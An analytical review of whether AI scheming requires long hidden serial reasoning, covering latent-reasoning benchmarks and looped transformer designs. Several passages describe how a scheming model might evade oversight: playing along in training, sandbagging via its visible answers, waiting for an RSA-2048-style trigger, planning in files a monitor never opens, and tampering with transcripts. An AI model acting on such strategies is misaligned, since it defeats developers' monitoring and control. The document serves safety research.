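*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the Redwood Research paper that defines NLS depth, argues that the most worrying tasks need a lot of serial thought. Its examples are starting an unauthorised deployment inside the developer's company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but the paper suggests that it may eventually have to settle on one, develop it and revise it. Revision is serial because the model has to find a flaw in the plan before fixing it.

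Stored knowledge may not help a schemer much in choosing when to act. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone deciding whether to attempt a coup in a surveillance state, where the police keep staging fake opportunities and control much of what that person reads. One failed attempt would give the developers a real schemer to study. But if the model waits too long, humans may learn how to control AI, perhaps with the model's help if it is assigned safety research. If it spends too much thought on checking, its assigned work suffers and training selects against the checking. A takeover might also require it to coordinate with other AIs.

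Cover stories add to the reasoning a schemer has to do. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can remember it, but the murderer has to make up the details and keep them consistent. Carlsmith has noticed the same thing in werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Honest players reason from what they see, while a deceiver has to work out what an honest player would say while pursuing a different aim.

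The best reply to this argument is that a schemer can choose an easier problem. It can give up early sabotage and act exactly like a loyal model until a very obvious opportunity comes along. Similarly, pretending to be loyal would have been far easier for a spy in the Manhattan Project than sabotaging the bomb. Carlsmith mentions an example from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Checking the factors takes hardly any thought, and the model would act on the theory that no tester could produce them as bait.

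But a schemer that waits for an obvious opportunity may never get one, and in the meantime it does useful work for its developers, which may include closing off opportunities to escape. How much reasoning scheming takes also depends on how capable the overseers are. An adult playing werewolf against children doesn't have to concentrate, and Carlsmith suspects that people who expect scheming to take little reasoning are imagining a similar gap in ability. Scheming most plausibly requires a lot of serial reasoning when the schemer is not far ahead of its overseers and has to act soon.

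### The case that it takes few

A model doesn't have to repeat at run time the thinking that training has already done, and training can also fit several steps the model used to write out into one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues also worry about *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Learning from a deeper model might give a shallow one skills it could not have worked out for itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

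Training itself could make a deceptive model more cautious. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) considers a deceptive model that developers catch with a fake opportunity to misbehave and then retrain. Hubinger guesses that the model would become more paranoid and stay deceptive, because a general reluctance to act is a smaller change than a new goal. Such a model would avoid many traps without reasoning about them.

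Depth measures can miss reasoning that has been compressed into stored answers, because the circuit storing them may be shallower than the reasoning that produced them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experts might rule out such circuits as unnatural. Ruling them out makes sense if the question is how sophisticated a system's reasoning is, but a stored plan can do just as much harm as a new one.

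However, a model has to learn a habit before it can rely on it. Training strengthens responses to situations that resemble the ones in training, and developers do not knowingly train their models to carry out a takeover. Carlsmith also argues that once "do well in training" has become a stored conclusion that drives good behaviour, training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that behaves well without an ulterior motive.

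A model can also keep the hidden steps few by spreading a scheme over many forward passes. Each pass is still limited in depth, but the visible output can carry results forward in an innocent-looking form. When the sandbagging model answers "C" to question 12, that answer becomes input to later passes, so the model can count its wrong answers so far by reading them. Fifty small decisions can produce an elaborate pattern of errors without any of them requiring a long hidden chain of reasoning.

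"C" records the choice but not the reason for it, so the model has to reconstruct the reason in later passes. That is easy if the reason is a simple rule, but much harder if the plan depends on an intermediate conclusion such as "nobody checks the logs on Thursdays, so the transfer should wait until then". The model would have to find an innocent-looking way to write that conclusion down, derive it again each time, or keep it in whatever hidden states the upper layers can still use.

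A small hidden decision may also be enough if it lets the model plan where nobody is watching. A model might decide in a few steps to plan in a file that the monitor never opens, and it could then plan there in plain text at any length. Sheffield and colleagues expect that misaligned models might want to move incriminating thoughts out of the chain of thought. They compare this to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which the AI agents involved tampered with their own transcripts.

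An agent can write down secret plans only if it has somewhere unmonitored to put them. If a developer monitors everything the agent writes, including its files and its messages to other agents, secret planning has to happen in the hidden states, where the depth limit applies. In stress tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models that needed written reasoning to do a task well struggled to get past a monitor. Developers therefore have some control over how many hidden steps a scheme requires.

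Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different acts. Playing along in training, or sandbagging a familiar test, seems to take only a few reasoning steps, and the model could store most of them. Evading competent oversight of an unfamiliar kind plausibly takes many. The first premise is therefore much safer for evading unfamiliar oversight than for playing along or sandbagging. This is a problem for developers, who rely on training and testing to find out whether they can trust a model with anything more.

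### Whether training would weed out the extra steps

Even a few extra steps might make scheming less likely to arise, if training favours models that waste no computation. This is the *speed prior* argument. An honest model and a schemer that plays along perfectly both get the highest score in training, so which one the developer gets depends on training's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to arrive at one solution rather than another when both perform equally well.

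Hubinger looks at two of these biases. A bias towards simplicity favours algorithms that take little information to specify in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A bias towards speed favours algorithms that take little computation to run.

Hubinger thinks simplicity favours the schemer. An honest model's weights have to specify what its developers want, or something that reliably points to it, and what they want is complicated. A schemer can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the developers want while it runs, using knowledge of the world that both models need anyway. But the schemer is slower, because the honest model goes straight to the task, while the schemer first has to reason that it wants gold coins in the long run and should therefore, for now, do what training rewards. Hubinger estimates that this takes "at least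 a couple of extra steps".

Carlsmith tries to compare the two effects. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and can take at most about 10,000 serial steps per input. Suppose also that deciding to play along takes ten steps, which the model must finish before it can start on its task. Those ten steps use about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith guesses that specifying a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a trillion-parameter model's parameters. For simplicity to outweigh the extra computation, training would have to weight a given percentage of parameters a thousand times as heavily as the same percentage of computation.

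Carlsmith assumed the ten steps for the sake of the example and calls the calculation hazy. Larger effects, such as how early the developer stops training, could easily outweigh a saving of 0.1%. The steps may also run alongside the task and add no delay, as they mostly did in the sandbagging example. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a reply to Hubinger, distinguishes between speed biases against programs that run for many steps, circuits with many gates, and deep circuits. Scheming in parallel with the task adds gates but need not add depth, so a bias towards shallow circuits might not penalize it.

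Hubinger raises a different concern, that a strong speed bias would make models worse. The evidence is a graph of language models of different sizes trained to translate. The smallest models that could fit their training data did worst on new data. But those models differed in the size of their internal representations, so the graph mainly compares parameter counts. It is weak evidence about serial steps, which a looped transformer can add without new parameters.

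More recent models give another reason to doubt that the extra time scheming takes matters much. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers did not train its written reasoning to look harmless. The model can reason for so many steps that a few spent on scheming would add little to the total. The post's author gives a 75% chance that if such a model started out with a short passage of scheming at the beginning of its reasoning, a similar amount of reinforcement learning would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

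Yet the model's reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments, so the post looks for explanations other than speed. (The author added "ordinary" after a commenter produced examples of an OpenAI model reasoning at length about how to get reward. Those came from environments designed to tempt it.)

### What recurrence changes

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through every layer, even if fewer would be enough. Hubinger notes that speed in such models is more a hard limit on computation than a preference for using less of it. Scheming puts a model at a disadvantage only because it uses layers that are then unavailable for the task.

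Latent recurrence raises the limit on serial steps without adding parameters. If Carlsmith's model runs all its layers four times, it can take 40,000 steps, and ten of them are 0.025% of the total. If it takes 1,000 latent steps, each a full pass through the layers, the ten are 0.0001%. That equals Carlsmith's percentage for parameters, so honesty's thousandfold advantage disappears. Carlsmith left open how the calculation applies to recurrent models and to models with a memory, which could decide once to play along and then look up the decision.

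However, the extra steps take time, and a developer can penalize that time during training. If a looped transformer can stop early when it has finished with a token, and training subtracts a small penalty from its score for each loop, a model that runs one more loop to think about deception scores slightly lower than an equally good model that doesn't. A developer can't penalize individual hidden steps this way in a model with a fixed stack of layers, because every token goes through the same number of layers.

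The loop penalty affects deception only when it takes an extra loop. Ten steps that fit into a loop the model was going to run anyway add no penalty, and rare deliberation adds very little. If a schemer uses four extra loops to check whether it is safe to act, but does this at only one token in 10,000, its average loop count rises by 0.0004, which is probably too small for training to discourage.

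Hubinger discusses a bias of this sort, which rewards a short computation on each input separately, and expects it to discourage deception on easy inputs. Deception might survive on inputs that need a lot of complex reasoning anyway. A hard cap on the loop count would limit computation on those inputs too, but it would take loops away from the problems the developer wanted them for.

Penalties on loop count also reward models for compressing their reasoning into fewer loops. A strong penalty might therefore eliminate schemers that deliberate and leave those that act from habit, since habitual scheming needs no extra loops. Habitual schemers would be less adaptable, but they would also be harder to detect by monitoring their reasoning.

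The developer's other penalties matter too. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising the length of the chain of thought could lead a model to skip important steps in its written reasoning. If written tokens reduce reward and loops do not, training would favour moving reasoning out of the text and into the loops, whether or not any of it is deceptive.

Recurrence could also weaken the protection that comes from training on human writing. The post on reasoning models attributes the lack of scheming in DeepSeek's model partly to this training. The model's written steps stay close to how people reason, and people who are trying hard to solve a maths problem are rarely plotting anything. A model that reasons in hidden vectors has no human examples of such reasoning to imitate. The author agrees that a human-level mind trained from start to finish as something like a recurrent network would be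 very concerning.

Because of such considerations, the author lowered their estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold. The author expects some of these reasons to hold even without written reasoning. But part of the reduction depends on long reasoning staying close to its human sources, and that part would apply less to a model that did most of its thinking in hidden states.

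## What models can work out without writing it down

Ordinary models can already do some reasoning in their hidden states, and that ability is the baseline for judging what recurrence adds. Researchers measure it by making a model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The model's score is its *no-CoT performance*. The tests use maths problems, trivia and puzzles instead of scheming because researchers can control the number of steps and check the answers. Most published results come from models that are not known to use recurrence, though companies keep the designs of their closed models secret.

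### Minutes of mathematics

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research, gave models about 900 fairly easy problems from school maths competitions and required them to reply with only the answer. Greenblatt summarised each model's results as a *time horizon*, using a method METR had developed for software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need to solve a problem that the model gets right half the time.

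Models do worse on longer problems, so the method fits a falling curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to solve a problem, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 1/2. If h is 3.5 minutes and b is 1, the model should solve 78% of one-minute problems and 33% of seven-minute ones.

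Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate it would reach about nine minutes by December 2026, so a recurrent model released now would have to beat nine minutes before anyone could attribute the gain to recurrence.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, this time with written reasoning, estimate how long each problem would take the median entrant in the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. Nobody timed people on the problems. If every estimate is double the true time, the correct horizons are half as long, but the doubling time is the same. If the estimates are worse for hard problems than for easy ones, the trend is wrong too. The time a person takes is also a poor guide to how many serial steps a model needs, because a person multiplying two four-digit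 numbers works out the partial products one after another, whereas a model can compute many of them in parallel.

Some newer models solve nearly every problem on tests of this kind. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. GPT-5.2 solved 23% without written reasoning, and the later GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. The researchers made most of the other models answer immediately by writing the start of their replies, but they could not do this with either GPT model, so the answers they scored for those two may not be a fair sample. Even so, such a large jump between two models from one company suggests that a score from 2025 is a poor guide to what models can do a year later.

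### Chains of facts

In a *two-hop* question, the model must answer one question before it can answer the next. For example, which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death? The model needs Tesla's age, 86, before it can identify the element, radon.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen Johansson's name near "United States" so often that it gives the right country without working out the year. The researchers therefore dropped any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

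Invented facts are a stricter control, because no earlier text can have linked them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models including GPT-4o on such facts and then asked questions that required combining them. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Both kinds of question take two steps, so a shortage of layers cannot fully explain the failures.

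Greenblatt went back to real facts but chose unrelated ones, and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated its scores.

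The most detailed recent results come from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 open models on chains of one to six facts, or "hops", from Wikidata, a public database. The study excluded chains with a direct link between two non-neighbouring items, and scored each model only on chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. When three of the largest models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

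The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of three-hop questions. On longer chains, Kimi, the best of them, fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek did no better than guessing at five. With real names in the prompt, which let the models use both memory and the text, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%.

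A second test from the same group was much harder. It listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for any point exactly two hops from a given start. The three models named a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two hops away only 9–40%. At three hops they scored 12–24%, no better than guessing, since roughly a quarter of the points in such a network lie at that distance. This task needs more than a chain of lookups because the model must also rule out every point reachable by a shorter route.

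It's unclear how many such hops a scheme would need. Greenblatt expects that when a misaligned AI gets its best chance to act, the relevant facts will not be in its prompt, so the lower scores for recall from memory are the more relevant ones. But those facts will also be much more closely associated with each other than Tesla's age and the periodic table. The model may even have stored the conclusion, as in the sandbagging example. Retrieving a stored conclusion counts as cheating on a test of multi-hop recall, but it would serve a schemer as well as reasoning would.

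### Finding a path without writing it

Planning a route is more like scheming than recalling trivia is. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests route planning on star-shaped networks, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The model sees a shuffled list of links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that end. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch from the others, so the model has to trace a whole branch, for example backwards from the target.

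Each trained model practiced on problems of a single length, with no credit for partial progress. A tiny eight-layer transformer learned to plan three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven when given a few examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

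Models trained on six-step problems from the start never did better than guessing, yet some models that had learned the method on five-step problems could then use it for up to eight steps. So the models had enough layers for eight steps, but training on the longer problems never led them to the method. Adding layers to the tiny transformer didn't get it past three steps either. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass, because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones.

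### Dots, counting and repeated questions

A model that must answer immediately can still do more computation if someone puts *filler tokens* between the question and the answer. These are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They once seemed useless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, though they warn that larger models might.

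Larger models benefited from filler tokens. Greenblatt's figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from tests with 300 counting tokens. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from 60% to 46%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found gains in open models too. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally, but only when they came after the question. Baherwani's results were more mixed.

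| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop recall | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Two-hop question about a letter in a name | 61% | 70% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 46% | 57% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 72% | 82% | Baherwani and colleagues |
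| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 35% | 33% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42% | 39% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Repeating the question can work as well as filler. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. With no worked examples in the prompt, it got 65% right when the question appeared once and 85% when the question was repeated five times. Repetition probably helps because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. The model processes the opening words of the first copy without access to the rest of the question, but when it processes them again in the second copy, it can attend to the whole question.

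None of this raises opaque serial depth by much. In the grid of tokens and layers, 300 filler tokens add 300 columns and no rows. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that because the filler's content is fixed in advance, all the extra computation stays inside one forward pass over a longer text. In the earlier 60-layer example, lengthening a 1,000-token prompt by 300 tokens raises the depth only from 4,740 to 4,800 by Sheffield and colleagues' formula. Published depth figures don't change at all, because they already assume a full context window.

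Filler helps with serial problems anyway because it lets a model make better use of the layers it has. Brauer and colleagues looked at where DeepSeek V3 held its intermediate results while it solved equations. With no filler, the values all appeared at the final position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model added two recalled facts and got the sum wrong, both facts were typically still present and only the sum was missing. Extra positions give the model more places to look up and keep information, which should make each step less likely to fail.

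The same holds when the model writes the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples of filler and told it not to reason in words. It produced its own filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted. Each filler token passed through the readable text, but numbers in a fixed order can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

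Extra parallel work may not explain every gain from filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B multiply when the filler tokens could not attend to anything before them. Those tokens could not have been working on the problem, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by shifting the model's attention. The team also tried to train the same model to use filler better, but got no advantage that lasted into testing.

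### Thousands of operations and a handful of steps

DeepSeek V3 has 60 layers and hidden states of about 7,000 numbers, so Redwood's approximate formula gives it a depth of about 5,160 at a context of 131,072 tokens. Yet without writing down the steps, large models start to fail after linking two or three recalled facts or following a path for about seven steps.

Much of the gap comes from comparing different units. The formula counts single arithmetic operations, and one reasoning step takes many of them. The earlier toy experiments used three layers per step. At 86 operations per layer, each step uses about 260 operations, and 60 layers allow 20 steps. That leaves a gap between 20 possible steps and the two to eight observed.

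Some of the remaining failures depend on where a model stores its facts. Brauer and colleagues summarise earlier research that traced two-hop questions through the layers and found the intermediate answer in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. Suppose a model stores the periodic table in layers 20 to 35 but works out Tesla's age, 86, only at layer 40. It knows both facts, but it can't look up element 86 because the layers that hold the table have already run. The researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, a path that a transformer lacks, and the model then corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers.

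*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* adds that models combine two facts reliably when the second lookup resembles ones from training, and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. It proposes looping as a remedy, because a looped model can use the same layers for both lookups.

Facts in the prompt avoid this problem, since attention can reach them from any layer. That fits the large difference in performance Detkov and colleagues found between prompted and memorized facts at the same number of hops. But the models also do worse with prompted facts than their depth should allow. A chain of six prompted facts has the same structure as the locker puzzle, so the doubling method would solve it in three rounds. DeepSeek was guessing by five hops, so it evidently hadn't learned this method.

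Training provides little signal for learning such methods. If a chain has six hidden steps and only the final answer earns a reward, a model that gets five of them right scores no better than one that guesses, so training doesn't reinforce the partial progress. When Xu and colleagues let models write out their steps and trained them on written examples, the models learned to solve 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

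A developer could deliberately close part of the gap. Baherwani and colleagues describe a method that trains a model on written solutions, then removes the written steps a few at a time. A model trained this way answered over half of a standard set of school maths problems with no visible reasoning. This training doesn't change the model's depth figure, so a developer that reported only that figure would not reveal the improvement. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, no training method can compress a long serial computation into a few tokens or a few hidden steps. That limit applies only to work that must be done in sequence, and most of what models now write out may not need to be done that way.

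## Running the same layers several times before each token

Looped transformers go back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, the first attempt to run many loops in a language model of reasonable size. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 800 billion tokens using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

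### A token's route through Huginn

Huginn has only eight layers of its own. Two entry layers come first, then a block of four layers that repeats, then two exit layers. For each token, the model does the following:

1. The entry layers turn the token, in its context, into a list of 5,280 numbers, called e.
2. The model fills a second list of the same length, the state s, with random numbers.
3. A trained matrix merges e and s into one list, and the four repeated layers turn that into a new s.
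4. Step 3 happens r times in all, each time with the same e and the latest s.
5. The exit layers turn the final s into probabilities for the next token.

The loop computes s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), where R is the repeated block and i counts from 1 to r. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Redwood's approximate formula gives a depth of about 10,700 at the 4,096-token context used in training, twice the depth of the 60-layer model in the earlier examples.

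Geiping and colleagues explain why the model receives the input e again in every loop by comparing the process to gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step depends on both the current position and the function. If the model received e only at the start, the outcome of a long run would depend on its starting state. When it receives e in every loop, the state can settle in the same place from different random starts.

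During training, the team drew a new random loop count for each small batch of text. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. Whoever runs the finished model can therefore choose the loop count. To save memory, the team adjusted the repeated layers using only the last eight loops of each run.

Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical, so the model could not distinguish one position from another. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and although its architecture was 132 layers deep, its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. The team fixed the problem with a lower learning rate and a different arrangement of normalisation steps.

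### Which tasks gained

More loops helped on every kind of task up to a point that varied by task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Geiping and colleagues report 43% at four loops, 59% at eight and 65% at both 16 and 32. Scores on school maths problems (from GSM8K) and programming problems kept improving for longer. After the team averaged the weights from late in training, Huginn solved about 46% of the maths problems at 32 loops and only 47% at 64.

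Comparing 32 loops with one exaggerates the benefit, because a model trained to loop performs poorly when stopped after one. The team also trained a baseline model with the same number of parameters that always ran the block once. After 180 billion training tokens, Huginn scored 54% on easy science questions with 32 loops and 34% with one, while the baseline scored 46%. Looping therefore added about 7 points on this test, not 20. On the maths problems, Huginn solved 9% at that stage and the baseline solved 2%. The baseline also used far less computation, and Geiping's group left a comparison at equal computation to future work.

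Huginn got its best maths scores when it wrote out its working, and running more loops made it better at each step it wrote down. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) instructed the same model not to write out its working and found that, even with more loops, it was much less accurate than when it reasoned in writing.

### Learning when to stop

Huginn can save time on tokens that need less work by stopping when two successive loops give almost the same prediction. Under this rule, it took 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, which suggests that a token's loop count is a poor guide to how many dependent steps a problem has.

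Ouro, a pair of models from ByteDance and several universities, learns its stopping rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times. After each loop t, a small component called an *exit gate* reads the hidden state and outputs a probability λ_t of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

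1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_n)

and the model stops as soon as this reaches a threshold set by whoever runs it. Suppose the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

Without intervention, training would push the gate towards always using the last loop, because later loops predict slightly better and so get more of the training signal, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, so that it continues when another loop noticeably improves the prediction of the next token. With an average of 2.5 loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 67% with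 all four loops.

Like the loop penalty, a gate trained this way discourages plotting only if the plotting takes extra loops. In practice, the gate may not save any computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops before choosing which one supplies the output.

### Why the loop counts came down

Most looped models built since Huginn use far fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model released in July 2026, runs its stack twice. So does Loopie, from the Chinese company IQuest Research. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) calls Loopie the most powerful open looped transformer to date.

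| Model | Date | Layers that repeat | Loops | Layers a token passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | February 2025 | 4 of 8 | 32 (training average) | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B | October 2025 | All 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | All 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie 20B | July 2026 | All 27 | 2 | 54 |

The last column matters more for hidden reasoning than the loop count. Ouro at four loops is deeper than Huginn at 32, because each Ouro loop runs twelve times as many layers. The two models from 2026 are no deeper than many ordinary transformers.

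Loop counts are low partly because training with many loops tends to be unstable. Zhu's group started with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the model's error. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) compared 6, 9 and 12 loops of a six-layer stack and found that the training signal swung back and forth early on, and that the numbers in the hidden state grew out of control at high loop counts. A redesigned version stayed stable at 12 loops.

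*Loop-μP* (2026) helps explain the growth. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state. In an untrained stack of distinct layers, the updates point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so a stack 16 times as deep produces a total update only about four times as large. When the same layers run 16 times, their updates tend to point the same way, and the total grows about sixteenfold. Shrinking each update in proportion to the number of loops corrects this.

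A second reason is that extra loops eventually stop helping. Ouro's developers tested it at up to eight loops, twice as many as in the later stages of its training. For the "thinking" version in this table, they trained the model further to write out its reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ouro 1.4B (%) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
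| OlympiadBench, Ouro 2.6B thinking (%) | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024, Ouro 2.6B thinking (%) | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes by the third loop, and scores on the two competition tests in the lower rows fall sharply after the fourth. Raising the loop count is therefore not enough to give Ouro longer hidden reasoning. Huginn handles extra loops better because its training included them, but its scores also stop rising.

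The number of useful loops varies between models. *LoopMTP* (2026) found that small looped models improved on question answering, maths and code up to seven loops and did slightly worse at nine. In a 170-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) found that gains levelled off at a higher loop count as training went on. If this holds for large models, developers with more computing power might find more loops worthwhile. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a way to train mixture-of-experts models with more than two loops, though its largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters.

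A third reason is that extra loops take more time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each one makes the user wait for another run through the block, and that a standard implementation also stores a separate set of attention records for every loop. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the developers' report on that model, found that two passes gave the best trade-off. Raschka adds that further passes improved the model only slightly while making training slower and less stable. Even *Loopback Transformer* (2026), a November study with models of 16 to 64 layers, repeats the middle layers twice in every configuration it lists.

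### Loops against new layers at equal cost

Running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once, so looping mainly saves memory for the weights. But if looped models perform better than ordinary ones for the same computation, developers have a reason to choose them regardless of the effect on oversight.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using N times the compute to make a model N times larger has usually worked better than using it to loop the model N times. To test whether Loopie could be an exception, they trained an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model for comparison. Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, trailed for the first 600 billion tokens of training, then led until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

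The team matched the two models by the time each training step took, not by the amount of arithmetic. Loopie needed less memory and so used the hardware more efficiently, which let the team make it bigger. As a result, its layers did about 42% more arithmetic per token. The result favors looping for developers who pay for hardware by the hour, but it doesn't show that looping is better than doing the same amount of arithmetic in new layers. In a separate test on small models, Gao's team compared N loops with N times as many layers. The added benefit of looping was largest at two loops and shrank quickly after that.

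SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, made a stricter comparison between looped models, which ran the middle half of their layers twice, and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, parameters and attention memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that most studies from around the same time found that looped models performed worse than ordinary ones at equal computation, and that a deeper ordinary model did better in a small study by Ouro's own developers. With two loops, looped models probably perform about as well as ordinary ones, with a modest advantage in some large mixture-of-experts models. These results give developers little reason to use dozens of loops.

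The order of the repeats also affects what kind of reasoning a loop allows. Given three layers A, B and C, Ouro runs them as ABCABC and Loopie runs them as AABBCC. Both orders have the same depth, but they give different results in the earlier example, where the model works out Tesla's age at layer 40 and its periodic table is in layers 20 to 35. In Ouro's order, the second pass takes the age back through the layers that hold the table. In Loopie's order, both runs of layer 35 finish before layer 40 begins, so the age arrives too late to be looked up in the table. Gao and colleagues chose Loopie's order because it scored better in long training runs and is easier to spread across many chips, but it gives up one of the main ways in which looping could help a model chain facts together.

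### New inferences or a better guess

A model could use its loops in two ways. In the treasure hunt, it could read one clue per loop and reach the treasure after the last, or it could guess the location in the first loop and refine the guess in the others. Only the first adds the kind of dependent inferences a long plan requires.

Measurements of the hidden state mostly suggest that loops refine it in small steps. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-2 with three looped sections and recorded how far the state moved in each loop. The movements became small within five to ten loops, while the jumps from one section to the next stayed large. They concluded that loops make fine adjustments. However, each looped section was only one or two layers long. The toy experiments mentioned earlier needed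 three layers per serial step, so a single loop in this model was probably too short to complete an inference.

In larger models, too, the state tends to stop changing. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis in which the state eventually reached a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. Once that happens, further loops leave it unchanged. Geiping's group also saw this for many of Huginn's tokens. On harder questions, the state sometimes circled in a regular orbit or drifted steadily in one direction. The team thinks the model might use these patterns for arithmetic or for counting loops.

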